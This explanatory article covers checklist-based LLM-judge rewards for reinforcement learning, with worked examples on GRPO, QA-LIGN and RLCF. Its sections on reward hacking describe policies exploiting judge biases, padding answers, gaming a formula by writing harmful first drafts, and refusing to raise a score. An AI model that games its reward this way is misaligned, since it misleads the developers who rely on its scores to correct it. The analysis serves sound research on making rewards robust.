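# Using LLM-generated yes/no evaluation questions as reward signals: accuracy, bias and reward hacking risks

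## What does it mean to train a model on answers to yes/no questions?

Developers usually make a chat assistant by first training a language model to continue text from a very large collection of documents, then training it further to shape how it responds to people. For mathematics or programming tasks, the later training can use an automatic check of whether the final answer matches a known one. No such check exists for a letter of condolence or medical advice. One substitute is to have another language model read each response and answer a list of yes/no questions about it. The answers add up to a score, and training pushes the assistant towards responses that score well. Often a language model also writes the questions, either from a set of principles or from the user's request.

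The model being trained is the *policy*, and the model that answers the questions is the *judge*. The list of questions is a *checklist*, though many papers say *rubric* and call each question a criterion. The score computed from the judge's answers is the *reward*.

Suppose a user asks which tree is the tallest in the world and how old it is. The policy writes two responses. Response A says, "The tallest tree is Hyperion, a coast redwood in California. It is 116 metres tall and 1,200 years old." Response B gives the same tree and height, then adds, "Nobody has dated it exactly; estimates run from 600 to 800 years." The judge reads each response separately and answers four questions.

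| Question | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply name the tree? | yes | yes |
| Does the reply give its height? | yes | yes |
| Does the reply admit uncertainty where it should? | no | yes |
| Is the reply free of factual errors? | no | yes |
| Reward (share of yes answers) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Both of A's failures come from one slip, the invented age, so this checklist counts it twice. A developer can correct for that with weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general reward for a prompt x and a response y as

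r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where cₖ is a question, s is the score for the judge's answer (here 1 for yes and 0 for no) and wₖ is the weight of the question. Equal weights of 0.25 give the table above. If the developer cared mostly about accuracy and put 0.7 on factual errors and 0.1 on each of the others, response A would drop to 0.20.

### From scores to training

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response and receives a number as its reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make well-rewarded text more probable and poorly rewarded text less probable. The policy never receives a correct answer, and the algorithm reinforces whatever earned the reward, regardless of the reason.

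How hard to push on each response is a separate matter. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, settles it by comparison. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the yardstick. Each response then gets an *advantage*:

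advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Add two more responses to the tree question. Response C names Hyperion and hedges about the age but leaves out the height, for a reward of 0.75. Response D gives only the name and an invented age, for 0.25. The rewards 0.50, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.25 have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.28. The advantages come to −0.45 for A, +1.34 for B, +0.45 for C and −1.34 for D. Training makes B and C more probable and A and D less, and it pushes three times as hard on B and D as on the other two.

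Advantages depend only on how scores differ within the group, so if all four replies had scored 1.00, or all four 0.25, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. GRPO runs often sample many responses for each prompt because each advantage depends on the other responses, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Most set-ups add a penalty when the policy drifts far from a reference model, usually the one it started as. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models assign different probabilities to the same text.

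Checklist scores can also be used in a simpler method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which each training example is a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on these pairs with a single classification-style objective can replace both the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. The objective makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

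### Why ask many questions?

The older standard is to train a model on a single overall judgement of each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the model being trained, called the *policy*, learns from the reward model's score. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, which turns written principles into questions, object that a single score doesn't show the reasons behind it. A response may lose marks for a false claim, a bad tone or both, but the policy receives only a lower score. They add that a policy can raise a one-dimensional reward by refusing to answer, which is harmless but useless.

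Human labels can also be hard to correct. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Correcting a preference like this often means collecting new labels. With a checklist, the developer can rewrite one question or change its weight, and can count how often responses fail it. Mu and colleagues also observed that language models classify more accurately when the task is narrow, such as spotting an apology, than when they rate a response against a long policy document.

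Some evidence suggests that the policy benefits too. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, compared checklist rewards with rewards from a judge that rates each response directly on a scale. Its best variant improved on that baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller figure is probably the fairer one, because HealthBench also grades with checklists and so resembles the way the policy was trained.

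It is less clear whether a checklist is also harder to cheat. Dineen and colleagues expect it to be, and cameronrwolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, reasons that detailed criteria make judging more reliable and so leave less to exploit. But that reliability may not hold during training, because researchers mostly measure it on responses that nobody optimised against the judge, while a policy in training drifts, over many responses, towards whatever the judge happens to reward.

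### How the idea developed

In September 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* presented Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind. Its designers broke good dialogue into plain-language rules, asked human raters about each rule separately, and trained a model to detect rule violations. According to Mu and colleagues, they collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations.

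In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*) replaced human raters with a language model for judgements about harm. They wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each pair of responses, and had the model pick the better response by that principle. They then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and used it to supply the reward. Each judgement was still a single choice between two whole responses. Mu and colleagues later complained that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge a great deal of discretion.

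Meanwhile, people working on evaluating models rather than training them were splitting judgements into smaller parts. By 2023, Min and colleagues had scored factual accuracy by breaking a response into statements that each contain a single piece of information, as described in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025). In March 2024, Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *CheckEval*, attributed poor agreement between judge models to subjective criteria combined with rating scales, and replaced these with yes/no questions. Across 12 judge models, they found that the resulting scores correlated strongly with human judgements.

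From 2024 on, researchers began using answers to yes/no questions as rewards as well as for evaluation. Rule-based rewards fed a model's answers to yes/no statements directly into reinforcement learning, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used checklists to decide which response in a pair to prefer. QA-LIGN and *Rubrics as Rewards* combined checklists with GRPO. By August 2026, Shan and Shao had listed nineteen related methods, some of them for agents, images or audio.

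### Wrong answers, reward hacking and three ways to fail

A judge makes a *false positive* when it credits a response for a question the response does not satisfy, and a *false negative* when it denies credit the response deserves. Suppose the judge misses the invented age in response A and finds the reply free of factual errors. That single false positive raises A's reward from 0.50 to 0.75 and its advantage from −0.45 to +0.23, so training makes the reply with the wrong age more probable instead of less. It would be a false negative if the judge failed to count "Nobody has dated it exactly" as an admission of uncertainty, and B would lose part of its lead.

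*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its reward without improving, or while worsening, what its designers wanted to measure. Some definitions are stricter. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, uses the term only when the true objective falls as the reward rises. Neither definition requires an intention to cheat. Bai and colleagues saw an early case when they trained their models for too long. The models could become overly harsh, or add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts.

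The best-known measurement of the effect concerns learned reward models and predates checklist rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human labels, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. It labelled the data on which they trained smaller *proxy* reward models. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, true quality first rose and later fell, even as the proxy's score went on climbing. Under reinforcement learning the true score followed

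R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α governs the gain and β the eventual loss. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ran a larger variant, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to fit the proxy and K is the divergence allowed to the policy. Letting K grow faster than log M risks over-optimisation, and because log M grows slowly, even a large increase in data allows only a little more divergence. Neither formula applies directly to a judge with a checklist, which is not a reward model fitted to M comparisons, but optimising hard against an imperfect score is hazardous in both cases.

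With a checklist, the imperfection can come from three places.

Suppose the judge errs at random, with a false positive rate p and a false negative rate q that don't depend on the response. A satisfied question then earns 1 − q on average and an unsatisfied one earns p, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. If both rates are 10%, the gap is 0.8. Learning gets slower and noisier, but the better response still scores higher on average. Gao and colleagues derive a similar result for a reward equal to true quality plus independent noise. Some of the optimisation is wasted on selecting lucky noise, in proportion to its variance, but under their assumptions about the noise, true quality keeps rising with the score. Such noise therefore doesn't explain why true quality fell in their experiments. They attribute the fall mostly to proxies that break down on responses unlike their training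 data.

**The judge errs systematically.** It makes the same kind of mistake whenever a response has a particular feature. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as optimisation pressure building up on the bias. Its examples of bias include favouring long answers and flattery. In the tree example, a judge might find an admission of uncertainty wherever the phrase "I may be wrong" appears. The policy controls whether that phrase appears, so training can find the error and make it more common, which it can't do with random errors.

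**The questions omit something that matters.** None of the four questions about the tree concerns length, so a reply that adds ten paragraphs on redwood ecology to the same facts still earns 1.00, even though the judge answers every question correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from judge error and describes a medical training run in which it happened. Strong judges with the checklist mostly preferred the trained model, while judges of the same class without it mostly preferred the model from before training. The checklist rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised verbosity or factual drift, and a more accurate judge would not have changed that.

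## How does a set of principles become a reward?

QA-LIGN (Dineen et al., 2025) trains a model to follow three principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Strong language models expand the principles into a long checklist of questions. A judge answers the questions, and fixed formulas turn the answers into a reward for GRPO. The formulas and their constants are public, so anyone can work out what they reward. One formula rewards a bad first draft.

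### From three principles to 167 questions

Dineen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini write the questions from a few examples. The researchers then lightly edited the questions, removed duplicates and kept the list fixed throughout training. The list covers 40 *dimensions*, narrower topics such as clarity or child safety, with 14 under harmlessness and 13 under each of the other two principles. A typical dimension has one yes/no question and three questions that ask for a grade from A to F.

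| Principle | Dimension | Yes/no question | One of the graded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Avoidance of Physical Harm | Does the response avoid providing specific steps or tools to cause harm? | How effectively does the response guide the person to better, safer options? |
| Helpfulness | Clarity | Is the response easy to read and understand? | How clearly does the response define any technical terms or concepts, if used? |
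| Honesty | Transparency | Does the response clearly disclose uncertainties, limitations, or assumptions? | How clearly does the response indicate the source of information or reasoning? |

Only 42 of the 167 questions are yes/no questions. They serve as *gates*, meaning a "no" overrides the grades in the same dimension. The other 125 are answered with letter grades, so three quarters of the checklist relies on the kind of rating scale that *CheckEval* blamed for disagreement between judges.

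Some of the gates also bundle several questions into one. The honesty gate in the table covers uncertainties, limitations and assumptions, and another checks whether the information is both correct and verifiable. A judge could defend either answer for a true claim that nobody can look up. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) later required each item to capture a single behaviour. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, and estimated the items' weights from a model's rankings of responses instead of setting them by hand.

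Many of the questions will not be relevant to a given request. For example, a question about technical terms makes no sense for a reply that uses none. QA-LIGN therefore lets the judge answer "NA" instead of giving a grade or a true/false answer. For each question, the judge receives the user's prompt and the response, and gives a one-sentence reason with its answer. The published pseudocode has no rule for combining NA answers with the others, so it is unclear what score a dimension gets when none of its questions apply. The example below assumes that NA answers are ignored.

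### From answers to a score

The calculation has four steps.

1. Letter grades become numbers: A is 1, B is 0.5, C is 0.1, D is −0.5 and F is −1. Pluses and minuses make no difference.
2. If a response fails any gate in a dimension, that dimension scores −1. If it passes them all, the dimension takes its lowest grade.
3. The average of the dimension scores within each principle gives s_hlp for helpfulness, s_hon for honesty and s_har for harmlessness. Each lies between −1 and 1.
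4. The three averages combine into one reward:

r = min(s_har, (s_hlp + s_hon + s_har) / 3)

The reward is the average of the three principle scores or the harmlessness score, whichever is lower. When the harmlessness score is lower, making the response more helpful doesn't raise the reward. A blanket refusal doesn't score especially well, because its low helpfulness reduces the average.

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" The policy's first answer recommends hiding a sleeping tablet in a sausage and says this is completely harmless. Its second suggests talking to the owner, keeping a log of the barking and then complaining to the council, and warns that noise rules vary by area. The table shows the scores for both on six of QA-LIGN's 40 dimensions, using judge's answers made up for this example.

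| Dimension | First answer: gate and grades | Score | Second answer: gate and grades | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of Physical Harm (harmlessness) | no | −1 | yes; A, A, A | 1 |
| Language Sensitivity (harmlessness) | yes; A, A, B | 0.5 | yes; A, A, A | 1 |
| Relevance (helpfulness) | yes; A, B, B | 0.5 | yes; A, A, B | 0.5 |
| Clarity (helpfulness) | yes; A, A, NA | 1 | yes; A, A, NA | 1 |
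| Truthfulness (honesty) | no | −1 | yes; A, B, A | 0.5 |
| Transparency (honesty) | no | −1 | yes; A, B, C | 0.1 |

The first answer averages −0.25 for harmlessness, 0.75 for helpfulness and −1 for honesty. The mean of these scores is −0.17, but the harmlessness score is lower, so the reward is −0.25. The second answer averages 1, 0.75 and 0.3. Its harmlessness score is higher than the mean, so the reward is the mean, 0.68.

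A harmful response can still get a high reward if the judge fails it on only one harmlessness dimension, although Dineen and colleagues write that the minimum in the last step gives harmful responses a negative reward regardless of their other qualities. A failed gate sets only its own dimension to −1, and harmlessness has 14 dimensions. A response that fails one and gets As in the other 13 has an s_har of (13 − 1) / 14, or 0.86, and its reward can be just as high. With perfect grades elsewhere, a response would have to fail eight harmlessness dimensions before its reward turned negative. Real harmful responses probably get lower rewards than this, because instructions for hurting someone would fail several related dimensions together, and irrelevant ones may drop out of the average.

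### Why a bad draft pays

QA-LIGN scores more than one answer per response. The policy writes a draft, a short reflection on what was wrong with it, and then a revision. To teach this format, Dineen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples. A program ran the checklist on each draft and had a model summarize the draft's weakest points in a sentence or two beginning "Hmm, my initial response". A safety-tuned model wrote the revisions. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the policy wrote all three parts itself.

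The judge scores the draft and the revision separately with the formula above. Call the results R₁ for the draft and R₂ for the revision. To encourage real self-correction, the final reward adds a bonus for improvement and a penalty for getting worse:

reward = R₁ + R₂ + α(R₂ − R₁) if R₂ > R₁

reward = R₁ + R₂ − β(R₁ − R₂) otherwise

In all experiments, α was 10 and β was 1. For the dog question, with R₁ = −0.25 and R₂ = 0.68, the two scores add up to 0.43 and the bonus adds 9.33, for a total of 9.77. If the policy had given the good answer first and repeated it as the revision, it would have received no bonus and the total would have been 1.37.

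That gap is no accident of the example. The following is arithmetic from the published formula, not a finding that Dineen and colleagues report. With their constants, the two lines simplify to

reward = 11R₂ − 9R₁ if the revision beats the draft

reward = 2R₂ otherwise

For a given revision, a better draft never raises the reward. If the revision scores higher than the draft, each one-unit increase in the draft's score lowers the reward by 9. Otherwise, the draft's score cancels out.

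| Draft (R₁) | Revision (R₂) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 20 |
| −1 | 0 | 9 |
| −1 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The worst possible draft followed by a perfect revision receives ten times the reward of two perfect answers. Even a bad revision, scoring −0.6, receives more reward than two perfect answers if the draft was bad enough.

Under GRPO, the effect matters whenever drafts differ within a group. For example, five responses to the dog question might all end in the same good revision, with R₂ = 0.68. Two begin with the sleeping-tablet draft, which scores −0.25, one with a mediocre draft that scores 0.2, and two with a draft as good as the revision. Their rewards are 9.77, 9.77, 5.72, 1.37 and 1.37, which give advantages of +1.11, +1.11, +0.03, −1.13 and −1.13. Training therefore raises the probability of the two responses that first recommended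 drugging the dog and lowers that of the two that were sensible from the start.

Setting both α and β below 1 would remove the problem, because a better draft would always raise the reward and, for any given draft, a better revision would still earn more.

Dineen and colleagues observed that harmful content persisted in the drafts after training, which they attributed to the short run of 100 updates. They expected drafts to improve with more training because the reward scores both the draft and the revision. But the formula gives the model an incentive to write worse drafts. This incentive may not have caused the result, since the starting model already complied with most harmful requests and 100 updates may have been too few to change its drafts under any reward. Longer training could still improve the drafts, because the same parameters produce both parts, and a model that learns to refuse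 in the revision might also start refusing in the draft. Tracking R₁ over two longer runs, one with α at 10 and one with α below 1, would show whether the incentive affects the drafts.

They also checked for reward hacking by hand. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs of drafts and revisions written for prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They rated 98% of the drafts and at most 2% of the revisions harmful, and judged 98.2% of the corrections to be genuine rather than cosmetic improvements. This is good evidence that the revisions were better than the drafts. But a policy that had learned to exploit the formula would also write a harmful draft and then genuinely improve it, so the check can't rule out reward hacking.

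Their own example of a successful correction is also only a partial success. Asked to review a product it had never used, the policy first wrote a glowing five-star review. In its revision, it said that it hadn't tried the product, but still gave it two stars and praised the packaging.

### How well did it work?

Dineen and colleagues started from an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to answer harmful requests with few refusals. A frozen copy of the same model served as the judge, because safety-tuned models often refuse to assess harmful text. They trained on 1,600 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. Each of the 100 updates used 16 prompts with five responses per prompt, so the policy saw every prompt once.

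For comparison, they trained the same starting model with DPO on the same prompts, once for 100 steps and once for 800. The preferred response in each pair came from Meta's safety-tuned Llama and the rejected one from the uncensored version.

*Attack success* is the share of responses to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe. Six general test sets contained mostly plain harmful requests. HarmBench had one set of direct requests and six sets produced with different attack methods. GPT-4o-mini counted false refusals on 200 harmless prompts. The table shows two averages for attack success, one across all prompts pooled together and one that weights each test set equally.

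| | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps | QA-LIGN, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, general tests, pooled | 34.85% | 18.41% | 18.72% |
| Attack success, general tests, equal weights | 61.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Attack success, HarmBench, pooled | 67.30% | 43.04% | 51.78% |
| Attack success, HarmBench, equal weights | 66.6% | 42.3% | 50.9% |
| False refusals | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.67% |

QA-LIGN clearly beats DPO at 100 steps, but its results against the longer DPO run are mixed. It loses on HarmBench by about nine percentage points, and the outcome on the general tests depends on how the results are averaged. One test set, ALERT, supplies 14,763 of the 16,236 general prompts (91%), so the pooled figures mostly reflect ALERT, where the two methods score almost the same. QA-LIGN's pooled figure is also slightly doubtful, because weighting its rate on each test set by the number of prompts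 gives about 16.6%, not 18.72%.

Llama Guard read only the text after the reflection, so harmful drafts didn't count toward QA-LIGN's percentages. This makes sense if a product hides the draft from users, as Dineen and colleagues suggest, but anyone reading the full output would have seen far more harmful text than these percentages imply. They also counted any response with no reflection or revision as harmful, which can raise the percentages.

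The difference in false refusals comes from a small number of prompts. On 200 prompts, 0.67% is little more than one refusal, against about ten and thirteen for the two DPO runs. The difference also has little to do with the checklist. Dineen and colleagues trained two more policies with GRPO from the same 500-example starting point, replacing the checklist with the existing reward models Skywork and URM, and these had false refusal rates of 1.00% and 0.67%. The researchers credit the draft-and-revise routine.

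These two runs are the fairest test of the questions, because the starting point and training settings were the same and only the source of the reward differed. On the general tests, with equal weights, attack success was 26.3% for QA-LIGN, against 41.9% with Skywork and 42.8% with URM. The preliminary fine-tuning can't explain the gap, since it only moved the average from about 73% to 72%. On HarmBench the lead is smaller, with 50.9% for QA-LIGN against 54.5% with Skywork and 55.1% with URM. Most of the advantage over Skywork there comes from one of the seven sets, which contains attacks written by another language model without examples. For two other sets, the table lists identical figures for QA-LIGN and Skywork, including the error margins, which looks like a copying error.

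The safety gains didn't come with lower scores on the three reasoning tests that Dineen and colleagues ran. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, QA-LIGN scored about 4% above the starting model and roughly level with the longer DPO run. Its responses did get much longer, averaging 1,406 tokens (words or pieces of words) on AdvBench, up from 665 for the starting model. Dineen and colleagues attribute nearly all of that increase to drafting, reflecting and revising.

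### What does it cost?

Each update uses 16 prompts with five responses each. Dineen and colleagues calculate the number of judge calls as questions × group size × prompts, or 167 × 5 × 16 = 13,360. But the judge scores both the draft and the revision, so the total should be twice that, or 26,720 calls per update and about 2.7 million over the whole run. The gates don't reduce the number of calls, because the judge answers all the questions in one batch and the program discards the grades behind a failed gate afterwards.

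Dineen and colleagues report that the QA-LIGN run took five hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 40 GPU-hours. GRPO with a single reward model took 5 GPU-hours, and each DPO run took 2. (Elsewhere they give 8 to 12 hours on eight GPUs for QA-LIGN, which would be 64 to 96 GPU-hours.) QA-LIGN therefore used about 20 times as much compute as even the longer DPO run, which did better on HarmBench, although they describe the 100-step comparison as one of equivalent compute.

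In return, a developer can look up which of the 40 dimensions pulled a score down, provided the judge's answers are right.

### Did anyone check the judge's answers?

Dineen and colleagues don't compare the judge's yes/no answers or letter grades on individual questions with those given by people or a stronger model.

The closest QA-LIGN comes to checking the judge's individual answers is a test of the final scores. The test used pairs of responses from an existing dataset in which one response was marked as more helpful, honest or harmless. QA-LIGN gave the better response a strictly higher score in 94.57% of pairs and at least an equal score in 96.38%. This shows that the scores usually rank two responses correctly when they differ clearly. It doesn't show how often any one answer is right, because the judge can get many questions wrong about both responses and still rank them correctly.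 The responses also didn't come from a policy being trained on this judge's scores.

A single wrong "no" at a gate can move a dimension's score from 1 to −1. Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that bias or instability in the judge would directly affect training, though they expect the large number of questions to make the reward hard to hack.

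## What other ways are there to write, answer and combine the questions?

QA-LIGN applies one fixed checklist to every prompt, relies mostly on letter grades and combines them with hand-picked constants. Other developers have varied each of these choices, and some have used the policy as its own judge.

### Who writes the questions?

At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, as short statements that are true or false of a reply, for example that it contains a brief apology or criticises the user's morals. They started from a policy document covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It sorts requests into three types: those the model should refuse briefly, those it should decline with more care (such as a request for methods of self-harm) and those it should simply answer. The same statement can count for or against a reply depending on the type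 of request, since "I can't help with that" is right for one type and wrong for another. The researchers labelled 518 synthetic replies by hand to tune the judge's prompts. They expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

Chatbots receive too many requests for people to write questions for each one by hand. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which uses a separate checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions. The paper tests two ways of generating these checklists. In the direct method, a language model reads the instruction and lists what a response must do. In the candidate-based method, four smaller models first write responses of varying quality, then the larger model lists the ways a response could fail and gives each question an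 importance weight from 0 to 100.

The designers compared the two on InFoBench, a test set of instructions with several requirements each. They checked 50 instructions by hand and had GPT-4o check all 500.

| | By hand: direct | By hand: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows naturally from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
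| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic (one thing per question) | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Judged the better checklist | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

When checked by hand for atomicity, the direct checklists scored 68 and the candidate-based ones 90, while GPT-4o found almost nothing wrong with either. The two checks cover different instructions, but the 50 checked by hand came from the easy part of the test set, so harder instructions can't explain the lower score. GPT-4o probably overlooks questions that ask about more than one thing, which would make it less reliable for vetting checklists automatically. The two checks also differ on which method is more comprehensive, although the designers describe the trends as consistent.

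Training with candidate-based checklists gave better results than training with direct ones on two of three tests. On FollowBench, the share of responses meeting every constraint was 75.3% with candidate-based checklists and 72.8% with direct ones. On IFEval, which contains instructions a program can check, such as word limits, the candidate-based average was 78.6 and the direct average was 76.9. On InFoBench, the two methods scored about the same, with 84.1 for candidate-based checklists and 84.3 for direct ones.

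A more recent method, *MatrixReward* (2026), shows the question writer four answers ranked by their existing scores and has it write three to five questions with weights from 1 to 3. If those scores favour long answers, the questions may favour them too, though the prompt includes an instruction to check that the user's query justifies each question.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured how much the questions matter compared with having a good judge. They could do this because they knew the true constraints in their training instructions. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 73.89 on IFEval and varied both the questions and the judge. The table shows scores after 200 training steps.

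| Source of the questions | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| The true constraints | 85.90 | 86.58 |

With the smaller judge, replacing the policy's questions with DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points, while keeping DeepSeek-R1's questions and moving to a judge six times the size added only 1.6. But good questions did not make up for a poor judge. When a copy of the untrained policy answered DeepSeek-R1's questions, the trained model scored 73.83, no better than before training.

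### What form does the answer take?

The simplest answer format is yes or no. Dash and colleagues tell the judge to output only one of those two words, and the reward is the share of yes answers. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses binary answers, with a separate judge call and a short justification for each question.

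A yes/no answer doesn't show how confident the judge was. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it outputs one, and Mu and colleagues use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely each statement about a reply is to be true. A reply that the judge finds 95% likely to contain an apology then scores higher than one at 55%, though both would count as a yes. They also multiply the probabilities of several statements to estimate how likely a reply is to belong to a class, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content".

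RLCF uses yes/no questions but has the judge answer each with a number from 0 to 100. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so RLCF averages 25 for each question. Scoring the training data this way took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with 40 hours with five samples per question. Five samples gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent gains on FollowBench.

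Language models are poor at some checks that are trivial for a program, such as whether a response contains the letter R at least three times. RLCF has a model write a short program for such a question only if the program can check the requirement exactly. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and the final score is the average of this result and the judge's score.

Because the two scores are averaged, a response that fails the program's exact check can still score 45 if the judge gives it 90. Averaging also gives some protection against bad programs. In one RLCF example, a user asks for a Spanish translation and the response is a jumble of several languages. The program gave it 100 and the judge gave it 0. On FollowBench, using both worked better (75.3%) than using the judge alone (73.8%) or programs alone (73.6%). But when training started from a model with no instruction training, leaving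 out the programs raised the result from 51.7% to 55.3%.

### What if a question does not apply?

Questions written for a single request mostly avoid this problem. With a fixed list, the developer must either skip irrelevant questions or give them a default score.

Mu and colleagues skip questions by request type, using a separate set of judge-derived inputs for each of their three types. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, choose five of 100 rules for each pair of responses. They prefer rules on which the two responses differ most, with a bonus for relevance to the prompt, so a rule about sexual harassment is unlikely to be chosen when the user asks how to put out a fire at work. Scoring every pair on all 100 rules would be slow, so they trained a classifier to predict the best five. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the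 resulting labels had the top safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. However, a judge's mistake can also make two responses look very different, so the selection may favour rules that the judge applies badly.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, faced the same problem with images. Some of their questions penalise additions that the user didn't ask for. This suits a request for a minimalist image, but not one for "a country road in an Impressionist style", where adding a few flowers is a fair creative choice. They had a model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied these questions only to strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand, and they agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

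The alternative is to give a default score when a response offers no occasion for the behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues take their items from Claude's constitution and score each one on a scale of levels, and the judge normally gives level 0 in that case.

A default answer for questions that don't apply does no harm when the prompt alone determines whether a question applies. Every response to that prompt gets the same score on the question, and this constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. A default is riskier when the response determines whether the question applies. For example, the question "Does the reply define the technical terms it uses?" doesn't apply to a reply that uses none. A default of no penalizes plain language, while a default of yes lets the policy earn the point easily by avoiding technical terms, even where the user needs them. Dropping the question gives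 the remaining ones more weight.

A compromise is to let the judge answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" and to use P(yes) − P(no) as the score, where P is the probability the judge gives to each answer. The score runs from −1 for a clear failure to +1 for a clear success. If the judge gives 0.90 to "irrelevant", 0.06 to "yes" and 0.04 to "no", the score is 0.02, close to the midpoint. The third answer is essential because with only two, P(yes) − P(no) equals 2P(yes) − 1, which is P(yes) on a different scale, and the score for an irrelevant question depends on the judge's guess.

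### How do the answers become one number?

Most systems still use a weighted sum, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Some questions describe faults and carry negative weights. *RAR^2* (2026) writes the usual formula as

S = (1/W) · Σ wₖcₖ, with W = Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the weight of question k and cₖ is its score, here 1 for yes and 0 for no. W adds up only the positive weights, so a response that does everything right and nothing wrong scores 1 however many questions there are.

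This example reuses the question about the tallest tree, with new weights. Response A gives a made-up age for the tree, response B says that nobody has dated it exactly, and a third response says only that trees are beautiful.

| Question | Weight | A | B | Off-topic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply name the tree? | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Does it give the height? | 3 | yes | yes | no |
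| Does it admit uncertainty about the age? | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Does it state an invented age as fact? | −4 | yes | no | no |
| Score, fault subtracted | | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Score, fault flipped | | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

W is 10, so response A scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 0.40. In the last row, a response instead earns credit for avoiding the fault, which changes the weight to +4 and raises the denominator to 14. Response A invents an age, so it gets none of those 4 points and scores (5 + 3) / 14, or 0.57. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) recodes faults this way, giving a response a 1 for avoiding a fault.

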